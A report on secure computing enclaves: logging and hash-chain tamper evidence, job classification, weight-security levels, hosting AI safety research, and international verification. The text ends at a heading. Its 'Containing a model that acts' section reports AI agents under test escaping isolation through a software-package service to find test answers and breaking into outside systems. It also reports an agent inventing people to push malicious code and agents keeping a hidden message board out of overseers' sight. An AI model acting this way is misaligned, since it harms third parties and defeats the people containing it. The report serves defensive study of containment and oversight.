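NIH's September 2025 guidebook gave a 30-month retention period for logs, based on a 2021 White House memorandum. The White House withdrew that memorandum in May 2026. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) explained that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

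The shorter period could make a leak harder to trace. If genomes appear for sale 18 months after somebody downloaded them, a log kept for 30 months could identify the account, but a log kept for 12 months would already have been deleted. The new period is a minimum, so NIH could keep its logs longer.

NIH's security rules for data users add no logging requirements beyond those in SP 800-171, though users and their universities agree to support NIH's investigations and provide information. NIH can see in a repository's log that the professor downloaded a dataset, but it depends on the university's or Oak Ridge's logs to learn what happened to the data afterward.

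### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A log is weak evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. One remedy uses a hash function, which computes the same kind of digital fingerprint, or hash, that attestation uses to check software. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the current entry and on the previous hash:

h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

Here H is the hash function, and h(*i*) is the hash stored with entry *i*. Each hash includes the one before it, so changing an entry changes all the later hashes.

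A toy function is enough to show how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of files exported that day, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 500. On Monday the team exported 12 files:

7 × 500 + 12 = 3,512, so the hash is 512

The table continues the chain through Wednesday. The last column shows the correct hashes if an administrator changes Tuesday's entry from 900 files to 9.

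| Entry | Files exported | Original hash | Hash if Tuesday's entry says 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday | 12 | 512 | 512 |
| 2. Tuesday | 900 | 484 | 593 |
| 3. Wednesday | 5 | 393 | 156 |

If the administrator changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates Tuesday's hash gets 593 instead of the stored 484. If he replaces that hash too, Wednesday's stored hash no longer matches. But if he can rewrite the whole log, he can store 593 for Tuesday and 156 for Wednesday, and the false chain will be consistent.

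He is caught only if someone outside his control already has the original hash of the altered entry, or of a later one, when he makes the change. Suppose the enclave sent Wednesday's hash, 393, to the hospital before he altered the log. The hospital can later ask for the log, recalculate the chain and get 156 instead of 393. If it had only Monday's hash, it would notice nothing, because 512 is the same in both versions.

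An outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. If the administrator deletes Wednesday's entry, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but the hospital has a hash that matches no remaining entry.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since 1,900 files on Tuesday would give the same hash as 900. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make finding such a match infeasible. Its hashes take up 32 bytes each, so sending one every hour for a year would require little storage:

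32 bytes × 24 hours × 365 days = about 280 kilobytes

The hospital could keep these hashes without receiving any of the log's contents. An administrator could still rewrite entries made since the last hourly hash, so copying the hash more often leaves less time for tampering.

Federal rules only partly require this protection. Vought directs agencies to be encrypting and regularly hashing their logs by mid-2027. His memorandum does not require anyone outside the agency to hold the hashes, so an agency could comply with a hash chain that its own administrators can rewrite.

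Even a well-protected chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since its hash left the system. If the administrator tampered with the logging program before Tuesday, the program could have recorded 9 files from the start and produced a valid hash. Attestation could help by showing which logging software started. The enclave could also immediately send a copy of each entry to a server that different staff control. That server needs strong protection too. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* quotes a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a compromised logging system can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence".

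### Identifying what a job was doing

A data owner may want to check that a job was really the project it approved. The scheduler records the job's name, but the user chooses that name and could call any program "tumor-model". Researchers have therefore tried to classify jobs by how they use the machine.

This work began largely as a way to plan and run supercomputers. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) combined job accounting records with measurements of memory use, file system performance and how programs divided their work. Accounting records were available for almost all the production systems studied, but detailed performance data for only eight. An investigator may likewise find that a center never collected the measurements they need.

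GPU counters give more detail about how jobs run. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin (2025) used counters from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at NERSC, to measure how evenly each job spread its work across GPUs and how steady the activity was over time. They also sorted jobs by whether calculation or memory limited their speed.

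The sorting method, called a roofline, compares the number of calculations a program performs with the amount of data it moves. Suppose a GPU can perform 20 trillion calculations and move 2 trillion bytes per second. These are round numbers for illustration:

20 trillion ÷ 2 trillion = 10 calculations per byte

A program that performs 50 calculations for each byte it moves is limited by the GPU's calculating speed, while one that performs only 2 spends much of its time waiting for data. Knowing this ratio helps a programmer speed up a job, but it isn't enough to identify the job's purpose. Training a language model and simulating a molecule can both have the same limit, and a language model's limit may change when it switches from training to writing text.

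Combining more measurements can narrow the possibilities. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) promotes the use of data from storage, networks, power and other sensors to identify the computing characteristics of unknown jobs. *Minos* (2026) classifies GPU programs by performance and power use so that a center can apply the same improvements to similar programs without testing each one in detail. Grouping unrelated programs that behave alike is useful for that purpose, but it is a source of error for an investigator.

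*Catch Me If You Can* (2020) is closer to what an investigator needs because it tries to identify the programs themselves. It uses one power sensor for a whole rack, whereas earlier work needed a meter on every node, and it makes no assumption about how many programs are running. A rack sensor is cheaper and outside the users' control, but it records the combined power of every job in the rack.

Even a very accurate classifier would raise many false alarms if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a center runs 10,000 jobs a month and 20 are unauthorized AI training. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

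- 20 × 95% = 19 unauthorized jobs flagged
- 9,980 × 5% = 499 legitimate jobs flagged.

Only about one flagged job in 27 would be unauthorized. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a flag should lead to a closer look at the job before any penalty.

Accuracy would probably also fall if users tried to evade the classifier. A user could split a long run into many short jobs, limit the GPUs' power or add pointless calculations. These tricks waste time and computing power, so they are more practical for a small experiment than for a run that occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks.

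Misuse is hardest to spot inside a project that already has permission to train models. If the hospital team trained its approved model on a second set of records without permission, the counters and power readings would look almost the same. The file access log would be more useful, if the enclave recorded which files the job opened.

### Too much data, and too little

Some evidence never reaches the log or does not stay there long. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records as one possible response to full log storage. On a system that does this, an attacker could generate millions of harmless events until the revealing ones were erased. Stopping the whole machine instead would preserve the evidence but interrupt every researcher's work.

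More detailed logging soon produces more entries than people can read. Suppose a job on 1,000 nodes opens ten files per second on each node:

1,000 × 10 × 86,400 seconds = 864 million entries a day

A reviewer who read one entry per second for eight hours would get through 28,800, or about 0.003% of the total. Centers therefore need software to summarize the logs and raise alerts. According to Help Net Security, CISA treats the output of AI tools used for this as derived data and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original records. CISA also wants people to review decisions with serious legal, privacy or operational consequences. Investigators should be able to go back to the entries behind an alert, because a summary may leave out important details.

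Detailed logs are also sensitive. A file name may contain a patient's name, and a full recording of an administrator's commands may include a password. NIH's list of fields includes researchers' email addresses and the internet addresses they connect from. Logs of a company's training run could reveal the size of an unreleased model and how long it took to train. The enclave therefore has to restrict who reads its logs, which limits how many people can check them.

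AI agents create a further problem because logs usually record their actions under their user's name. If the professor's agent copies 900 files, the log may look the same as if she had typed the command. NIST mentions "user or process identifiers" as possible contents of an audit record, but a process identifier only shows which program ran and can't show whether a person or an agent decided to run it.

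An enclave could give each agent its own account, linked to the person responsible for it. It could also save the agent's instructions and the commands it issued. Investigators could then tell whether the agent misunderstood a request or a researcher told it to take the files. The saved instructions may contain patient data, so they would need the same protection as the records.

### Whether audits catch misuse

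Little public evidence shows that reviewing logs catches researchers who misuse data. The most useful figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* reports 40 confirmed violations of NIH's genomic data policy between July 2018 and May 2024.

| Violation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
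| Research went beyond the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research broke limits on how others may reuse the data | 3 |
| Unapproved people accessed the data | 3 |
| Data still contained identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

NIH learned of these cases from renewal and closing reports, from researchers who reported themselves, and from whistleblowers. GAO does not mention log reviews as a source. GAO did not regard the ten missing citations as data management or security violations. The other 30 cases, over almost six years, were more serious. NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023 alone. So few violations could mean that researchers mostly behave well or that NIH misses most misuse. GAO warned that NIH might be missing unreported violations because it did not proactively audit security measures such as encryption.

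GAO has since marked its recommendation to NIH as implemented, because NIH introduced its new rules on logging, auditing and identity checks. NIH plans to use the resulting records to monitor compliance and investigate incidents. The records give investigators more to look up, but GAO based its decision on the new procedures, not on cases caught by using them.

NIH's All of Us program already monitors its users more actively. It collects genomes and health records from many volunteers and requires researchers to analyze the data on its cloud platform. According to GAO, the program conducts random audits, and the platform sends an alert when somebody moves a large amount of data or an unauthorized researcher connects from abroad.

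Federal auditors nevertheless found gaps in its controls. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that NIH had not ensured that authorized users' access followed the program's own policies. The report recommended one control to stop users from downloading detailed participant data and another to stop them from connecting from abroad without verified approval. HHS OIG listed both as implemented in April 2026. The audit identified weaknesses in the system, which is different from catching someone who exploited them. It also shows why an alert is a poor substitute for blocking a download, since the data may be gone by the time somebody reads the alert.

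UK Biobank's 2026 leak was discovered when its records appeared for sale. Logs may have helped trace the records to three institutions, but tracing a leak is different from detecting it as it happens.

A center could measure how well it detects misuse by placing invented patient records in the enclave, asking a staff member with an ordinary account to copy them out, and seeing whether reviewers notice and how long they take. Repeating the test with small, slow transfers would be especially informative, since alerts for large transfers are likely to miss them. Publishing the results would give data owners better evidence than a statement that the center keeps logs.

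## Whether such enclaves could hold restricted frontier and safety research

Oak Ridge designed CITADEL around veterans' health records, and most research enclaves exist to protect information about people. In some AI safety research, the model itself is the sensitive material. A company may want outsiders to study a model it has not released, or a team may train a model to give deceptive answers so that the team can test methods of detecting them.

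A public enclave could host some of this work today, mainly projects with small models. It probably could not protect a leading company's newest weights from a determined foreign government. Even all of the Frontier supercomputer is far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

### Four kinds of restricted research

Outsiders who study models with unreleased weights usually need more than chat access. They may record activity inside the network while the model answers, or fine-tune it to see how easily its safety training can be undone. Both require access to the weights, and the company's main fear is that somebody will copy them. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples come from Mistral and from Meta, which had been sharing its model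 with approved researchers.

Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Testers often switch off the developer's filters to see what the model can do without them. A biological test may consist of questions and answers, so it needs few GPUs and no internet, but some of the answers may be too dangerous to publish. In a cyber test, the model attacks simulated computers, and the danger is that it will reach real ones.

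Researchers also train models to deceive people or sabotage tasks, then check whether their detection methods work. A small model is often enough for these tests. Its weights have little commercial value, but it could do harm if somebody gave it access to real systems.

Training a frontier model would demand the most from an enclave, because it takes an enormous amount of computing and spies would want the weights, the code and the training methods.

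| Work | What must stay inside | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Studying unreleased weights | The weights and design secrets | A few nodes, more for fine-tuning |
| Testing biological abilities | Dangerous answers, and the weights if the enclave hosts them | A few nodes |
| Testing cyber abilities | The model's own actions | A few nodes and a simulated network |
| Training misaligned models | The model and its actions | Modest for small models |
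| Training a frontier model | Weights, code and methods | Tens of thousands of GPUs or more |

### Protection against a foreign state

RAND describes five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The table lists a small selection of the measures, and each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures |
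|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, restricted software for reaching the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Trusted execution environments, hardware limits on outgoing data |
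| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

San Diego's environment and many university enclaves follow SP 800-171. RAND lists that standard as one of dozens of measures at SL3, so an enclave can comply with it and still fall well short of SL3.

CITADEL goes further than SP 800-171 in some ways. Oak Ridge applies NIST's moderate controls to the whole facility, and CITADEL adds its own precautions, according to OLCF's *Citadel User Guide*. But SL3 also calls for software that lets approved users work with weights while making them hard to copy. On CITADEL, a researcher can open her project's files and send them out through the transfer nodes. That is reasonable for a hospital team with its own records, but a company lending its weights would have to trust every visiting researcher not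 to take a copy.

Oak Ridge's facility is further from meeting SL4. That level includes FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary US security baseline for cloud services, while the facility follows moderate controls. SL4 also calls for trusted execution environments where available, and Frontier appears unable to use them to protect work on its GPUs.

The limit on outgoing data would be easier to add. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in less than five hours:

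2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If hardware capped outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, giving staff much longer to notice it. The cap would also slow honest researchers exporting large recordings of the model's internal activity. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and others thinking them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

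Frontier as it is now would not meet SL5, because hundreds of projects use it and researchers reach it over the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts also disagreed about how much security is enough. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, in which case a modest upgrade to CITADEL might be enough. Others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If they are right, a state could steal the weights from the company anyway, and a second copy at Oak Ridge would add little risk. A public enclave would add the most risk between these two cases, where the company's own security works but the enclave's is weaker, because a spy would then target the enclave.

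An industry task force is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, drew on input from security staff at the leading AI companies. It proposes a network with no outside connections, where "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

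Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works from its internal activity, would take place inside these weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. That rule would suit a company with a stable set of tools better than a graduate student who changes her script 30 times a day. People would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter the protected areas unescorted, and would work in pairs. Oak Ridge's identity checks and project agreements are much less strict.

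*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide SL5, because it needs secure sites and counterintelligence support that companies cannot arrange alone. Companies also bear the full cost of each extra layer of security, while much of the benefit goes to the public. These are good reasons for a government to help protect frontier models, but not for a public research enclave in particular, since a government could provide the same help at a company's own data center.

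### Containing a model that acts

Enclaves mostly protect data from outside hackers, careless users and, in some designs, curious administrators. An AI agent under test is a different problem because it is a program that researchers deliberately put inside the enclave, and it may try to get out. Several disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how this can happen.

OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The environment had no direct internet access, but it included a service for installing software packages. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

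The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models it was offline. The earliest incidents occurred in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July.

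Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had allowed internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behavior had begun three days earlier.

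These incidents had different causes, but in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said they shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also emphasized human decisions, since the testers had asked the models to hack. Whatever the cause, an enclave's test environment must contain a persistent model even when staff have misconfigured something.

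CITADEL's compute nodes cannot reach the internet, which is a useful starting point. That would have blocked the open connections in the AISI and Anthropic cases, if someone had checked that the block worked. The OpenAI case is more worrying because that environment was also supposed to be isolated. FRIDGE, the British system, similarly includes a service that fetches software from approved public collections, so its operators would need to secure that service against the program running inside the system as well as outsiders.

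Running agents in separate jobs may also fail to stop them from communicating. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers said that agents had used an internal software service as a message board for weeks. When the company rebuilt the service and deleted the board, the agents recreated it by another method, according to Scientific American. CITADEL reboots its nodes between jobs, but a project's files remain on the shared storage, where one agent could leave notes for the next.

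Cyber tests are a particularly poor fit for a shared supercomputer. They usually need several virtual machines and a simulated network, while Frontier runs jobs from a queue. An escape from the test environment could also do more damage there, because one compromised node may expose many others. A small separate cluster would be safer and easier to rebuild after each test.

The first draft of SL5 does not solve this problem. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, and many defenses against spies should also work against it, but the draft includes no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. It does separate some of the risk by keeping experiments that AI models conduct out of the enclaves that hold the weights. A public enclave could do the same by keeping agents on different machines from any valuable weights.

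AISI's own remedies would also work in an enclave. It is adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. Live monitoring would be the larger change for an enclave that now reviews its logs after the fact.

### What Frontier could train in 30 days

Frontier has 9,856 compute nodes, each with four AMD MI250X chips, according to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*. Each chip contains two GPUs:

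9,856 nodes × 8 GPUs = 78,848 GPUs

One GPU can perform up to 47.9 trillion double-precision operations per second on its matrix hardware. AI training mostly uses less precise 16-bit numbers, for which the same hardware is four times as fast, at about 191.6 trillion operations per second (AMD, 2023).

Real training never reaches the peak, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose it reaches 30%, which is an assumption and not a measurement from Frontier. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the whole machine could perform:

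78,848 × 191.6 trillion × 2,592,000 × 30% = about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

At 20% of peak, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁴, and at 40% it would be 1.6 × 10²⁵. All three figures assume that one project has every node for a month and that nothing breaks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last row of the table is a projection that applies one year of that growth to Grok 4, not an estimate for any particular model.

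| Training run | Operations | Time on all of Frontier at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model from 2024 | Just under 10²⁵ | Less than a month |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 3.5 years |
| One year of growth beyond Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | About 17 years |

The Llama figure also comes from Epoch AI. Frontier could therefore train a respectable 2024 model in a month, but the leading companies would have moved on to newer models several times before it finished training a copy of Grok 4.

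Private data centers have pulled far ahead of public supercomputers. Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculated that the largest one could complete more than 20 such runs each month, and expected another, Colossus 2, to more than double that number by the end of 2026. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by a common estimate, so Frontier could complete a little over half of one such run.

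Frontier can nevertheless handle very large models. A team at Oak Ridge trained one with a trillion parameters on 3,072 of the MI250X chips, about 8% of the machine, according to The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have*. The software can therefore spread such a model across many nodes, but this doesn't establish that Frontier could give the model as much training as a leading company would.

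Capacity is much less of a problem for the other kinds of safety research. Each node has 512 gigabytes of GPU memory, so 2 terabytes of weights would fill four nodes. A team could run the model on perhaps a dozen nodes, with room for its working data.

Even an ordinary award would go a long way with small models. Oak Ridge's cancer group once received 140,000 node-hours on Frontier for a year. At 30% of peak, that comes to about 2.3 × 10²³ operations. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text:

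2.3 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 7 billion parameters) = about 5.5 trillion tokens

A team could train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on that much text. Fine-tuning an existing model to behave deceptively would take a tiny fraction of the award.

### The rule that results be public

The NAIRR pilot asks for research on AI safety and security and for research that needs sensitive data, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. A project on a company's unreleased model could arguably be both. But Columbia University tells its researchers that all results from the pilot must be open and publishable. Teams must also make their products, such as code and models, public "to the extent possible".

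That phrase leaves teams some room to withhold some of what their research produces. A team that trained a deceptive model could publish its training method and each detector's success rate but withhold the weights. A team that tested a model's knowledge of biology could publish the model's score without its dangerous answers.

The requirement for results is harder to meet. A company might object to any paper about a model it has not announced. Even without the weights, a paper may reveal how the company built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that valuable technical ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An output checker who can spot data that identifies a patient is unlikely to recognize a trade secret in a description of a neural network.

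NAIRR Secure has the same conflict with medical data. NIH currently forbids researchers to publish generative models trained on its controlled-access genomes, so a project with those data already needs some flexibility about its products. NSF could write similar exceptions for safety research:

- The team could delay a paper until the company had released the model or fixed a flaw, with a fixed latest date.
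- The company and a government testing body could receive the full report, and the public a version without dangerous details.
- An independent reviewer could settle disputes over what to remove, so that the company could not delete a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

Everyone should agree on the exception before the project starts, because the company has a much stronger reason to call a finding a trade secret once the researchers have found something damaging.

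The schedule is a smaller obstacle. The pilot awards computing time for 12 months and decides on requests monthly, which is quick for academic computing. Setting up a protected project would probably take longer, because the company and the host would first have to agree on who is liable if the weights leak.

### Other places to do the work

The simplest way to avoid moving the weights is to bring the researchers to the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential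 information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators can use the company's own hardware and tools without creating another copy of the weights. But the company chooses whom to admit and agrees with them on the scope of the work, and university researchers whose questions are awkward for the company have no comparable access.

Government testing bodies are more independent. As a trusted partner, AISI can have developers' filters switched off, and its July exercise covered seven models from different developers or generations. But a government host is not automatically safer, as the incident that followed shows. AISI kept an old rule on internet access for too long as models improved, and a university consortium could easily make the same mistake.

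Classified systems offer the strongest protection against spies. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, launched a cloud with Amazon Web Services that can hold information up to Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes nuclear weapons secrets. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud with enterprise authorization for such data. It will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and sites, and host its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science.

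That makes it a plausible place to test whether a model can reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons, because testers could compare its answers with classified facts. The announcement does not mention testing companies' models or how many GPUs the cloud has. The cloud is authorized for Secret material, while RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to Top Secret. Most academics lack the clearance to enter, and those who have it could not publish their findings freely.

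| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Company with embedded evaluators | No extra copy of the weights | Company chooses the evaluators and can redact |
| Government testing body | Can compare several companies' models | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| NNSA's classified cloud | Authorized for nuclear secrets | Closed to most academics |
| Public enclave such as CITADEL | Open to university researchers | Weak protection against a foreign state |

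### The case for and against a public enclave

Independence from AI companies is the best argument for a public enclave. If a public body allocated the computing time and an academic panel chose the projects, a company could not reward friendly researchers with access. Several teams could also repeat one another's experiments on the same model, which is difficult when each team visits a company under its own agreement.

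The reviews after the 2026 incidents show how few outsiders now do this work. OpenAI engaged METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic was in talks with METR about a review, and AISI also planned to use METR. METR, a small nonprofit, could therefore end up examining all three incidents, and it now has staff embedded at the two companies involved. Even if its judgment is sound, an error in its methods could affect every review.

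The strongest argument against a public enclave is that a company would have to create another copy of its weights. RAND warns that excellent security is wasted if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. An academic program with ten projects of six people each would exceed that limit, even without counting administrators.

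The company would also have to agree to supply its model. No NAIRR rule requires this, so the most secretive company could stay out. If a company could withdraw whenever it disliked a result, researchers would lose much of the independence the enclave was supposed to give them.

It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed NAIRR Secure for this use. Safety researchers could argue that their work is among the research needs the pilot was meant to identify, but the pilot's goals do not mention companies' unreleased models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* makes a related proposal for hazardous biological data.

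Transcripts of AI tests would be a better first project than model weights. After its review, Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and said it could not yet release more without exposing the affected organizations. METR was to see all the transcripts. In a secure enclave, several university teams could study them to learn, for example, how often a model realizes that its target is real and stops. Staff could read the results before export, as they already do with tables about patients. Someone would first have to remove any passwords and descriptions of security flaws from the transcripts, but a foreign government that stole them would not get the model.

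Small, deliberately misaligned models would be a sensible second step. Researchers could run them without internet access, on nodes that hold nothing valuable, and delete the weights afterward. The enclave's staff would gain practice in containing a program that tries to escape. They could also invite outside testers to attack the enclave, and publish how long they took to detect the attacks, before any company had to decide whether to lend a model it could not risk losing.

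## How international inspectors could oversee an enclave

National agencies, operators and data owners oversee today's secure enclaves. Oak Ridge runs CITADEL for DOE, Findata issues permits for Finland's audited desktops, and each FRIDGE project answers to its home TRE. As far as public documents show, none has given foreign inspectors a role. LUMI comes closest, because a group of European countries shares it and outside auditors check it against ISO 27001. But those auditors assess how well CSC protects its customers, not whether Finland is keeping a promise to another government.

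Governments might want international inspections if enclaves held restricted AI research. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more powerful models but let a few enclaves keep studying dangerous ones to make them safer. Each government would worry that the other was using its enclave to build a more powerful model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight. Rival governments would have even less reason to rely on each other's reports.

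### What inspectors would have to establish

| Claim | Evidence | How the host could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave is isolated as declared | Wiring plans, seals on network ports, connection tests | Hide a cable, or reconnect one after the inspectors leave |
| Only approved people entered | Door cameras, badge records, login records | Lend an approved account to somebody else |
| Only approved jobs ran | Scheduler records, power meters, reruns of declared jobs | Give a forbidden job an approved name |
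| Only approved outputs left | Recordings of outgoing traffic, searches at the exits | Hide data in an approved file, or carry out a drive |
| No undeclared enclave exists | Satellite images, chip sales, electricity records, whistleblowers | Put a small cluster in an ordinary building |

Isolation is hard to inspect on a shared supercomputer because nodes move in and out of the enclave. A Frontier node belongs to CITADEL during a protected job and returns to open science after a reboot, so inspectors could not seal its cabinet. Other users' work also obscures what the enclave is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that measuring a data center's total power reveals little about its AI work if other programs that use a lot of power run in the same building. It recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computing and from sensitive military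 sites. An enclave open to inspectors would therefore be better off with its own small cluster.

To check the jobs, inspectors could compare the declared work with what the machine appears to have done. Suppose an enclave has 1,000 GPUs and runs for 30 days:

1,000 × 24 hours × 30 days = 720,000 GPU-hours

Suppose the declared jobs add up to 500,000 GPU-hours, but inspectors estimate from power readings that the GPUs were busy for about 690,000. The host would have to explain the other 190,000. Real power readings would give a less precise estimate.

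A careful host would declare a false job of the right size to fill the gap. Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared work and check that the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a combination of these two methods, in which sensors estimate the total computing and physically secured chips rerun samples of it. According to the paper, the approach still has unsolved technical problems. It also needs a small cluster that both sides trust, because the reruns use the host's secret models and data.

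The enclave's outside connection is a convenient place to check outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device there that captures traffic for later verification. Inspectors could compare each outgoing file's fingerprint with those of approved files. An approved file could still be harmful, since a researcher can hide patients' records in a model's weights. The gateway would also miss data carried out on a physical drive.

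Inspectors can more easily check who entered, but cameras and badge records show only who came through the door. Someone inside could type commands for a colleague on the telephone or start an AI agent that nobody had approved. Hardware attestation could help with some of these checks, but a host with physical access to the machine may be able to forge it.

### Why nobody can rule out a second enclave from inside the first

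Records from inside an enclave cover only that enclave, so inspectors could monitor everything at a site in Tennessee and learn nothing about an undeclared computing site in Nevada. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons program despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA says its system had until then focused mainly on what states declared. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gave the agency more authority to look for undeclared material and activities.

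Inspectors inside an enclave might still find clues to research at a hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests reviewing the code of declared training runs for new methods. If a team suddenly uses a much better algorithm that nobody declared developing, the algorithm may have come from a hidden site. But finding no such algorithm proves little, because researchers at the hidden site could keep their discoveries secret.

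Large hidden sites are the easiest to find from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for computing equal to roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips (10,000 "H100-equivalents"). This figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. The study concludes that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

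Smaller sites could still do a lot of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and calculates that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit. The table extends this calculation to larger sites, assuming that each chip is equally efficient however many are used.

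| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | A large cooling plant on an unusually small building |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore complete a banned run in a couple of weeks. Developing better algorithms may take even less hardware. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models.

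Counting chips would narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. However, investigators could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and a million chips could fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

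Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests that governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Whistleblower programs only work if someone is willing to talk, and a secret project could be small enough to employ only loyal staff.

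### Procedures from arms control

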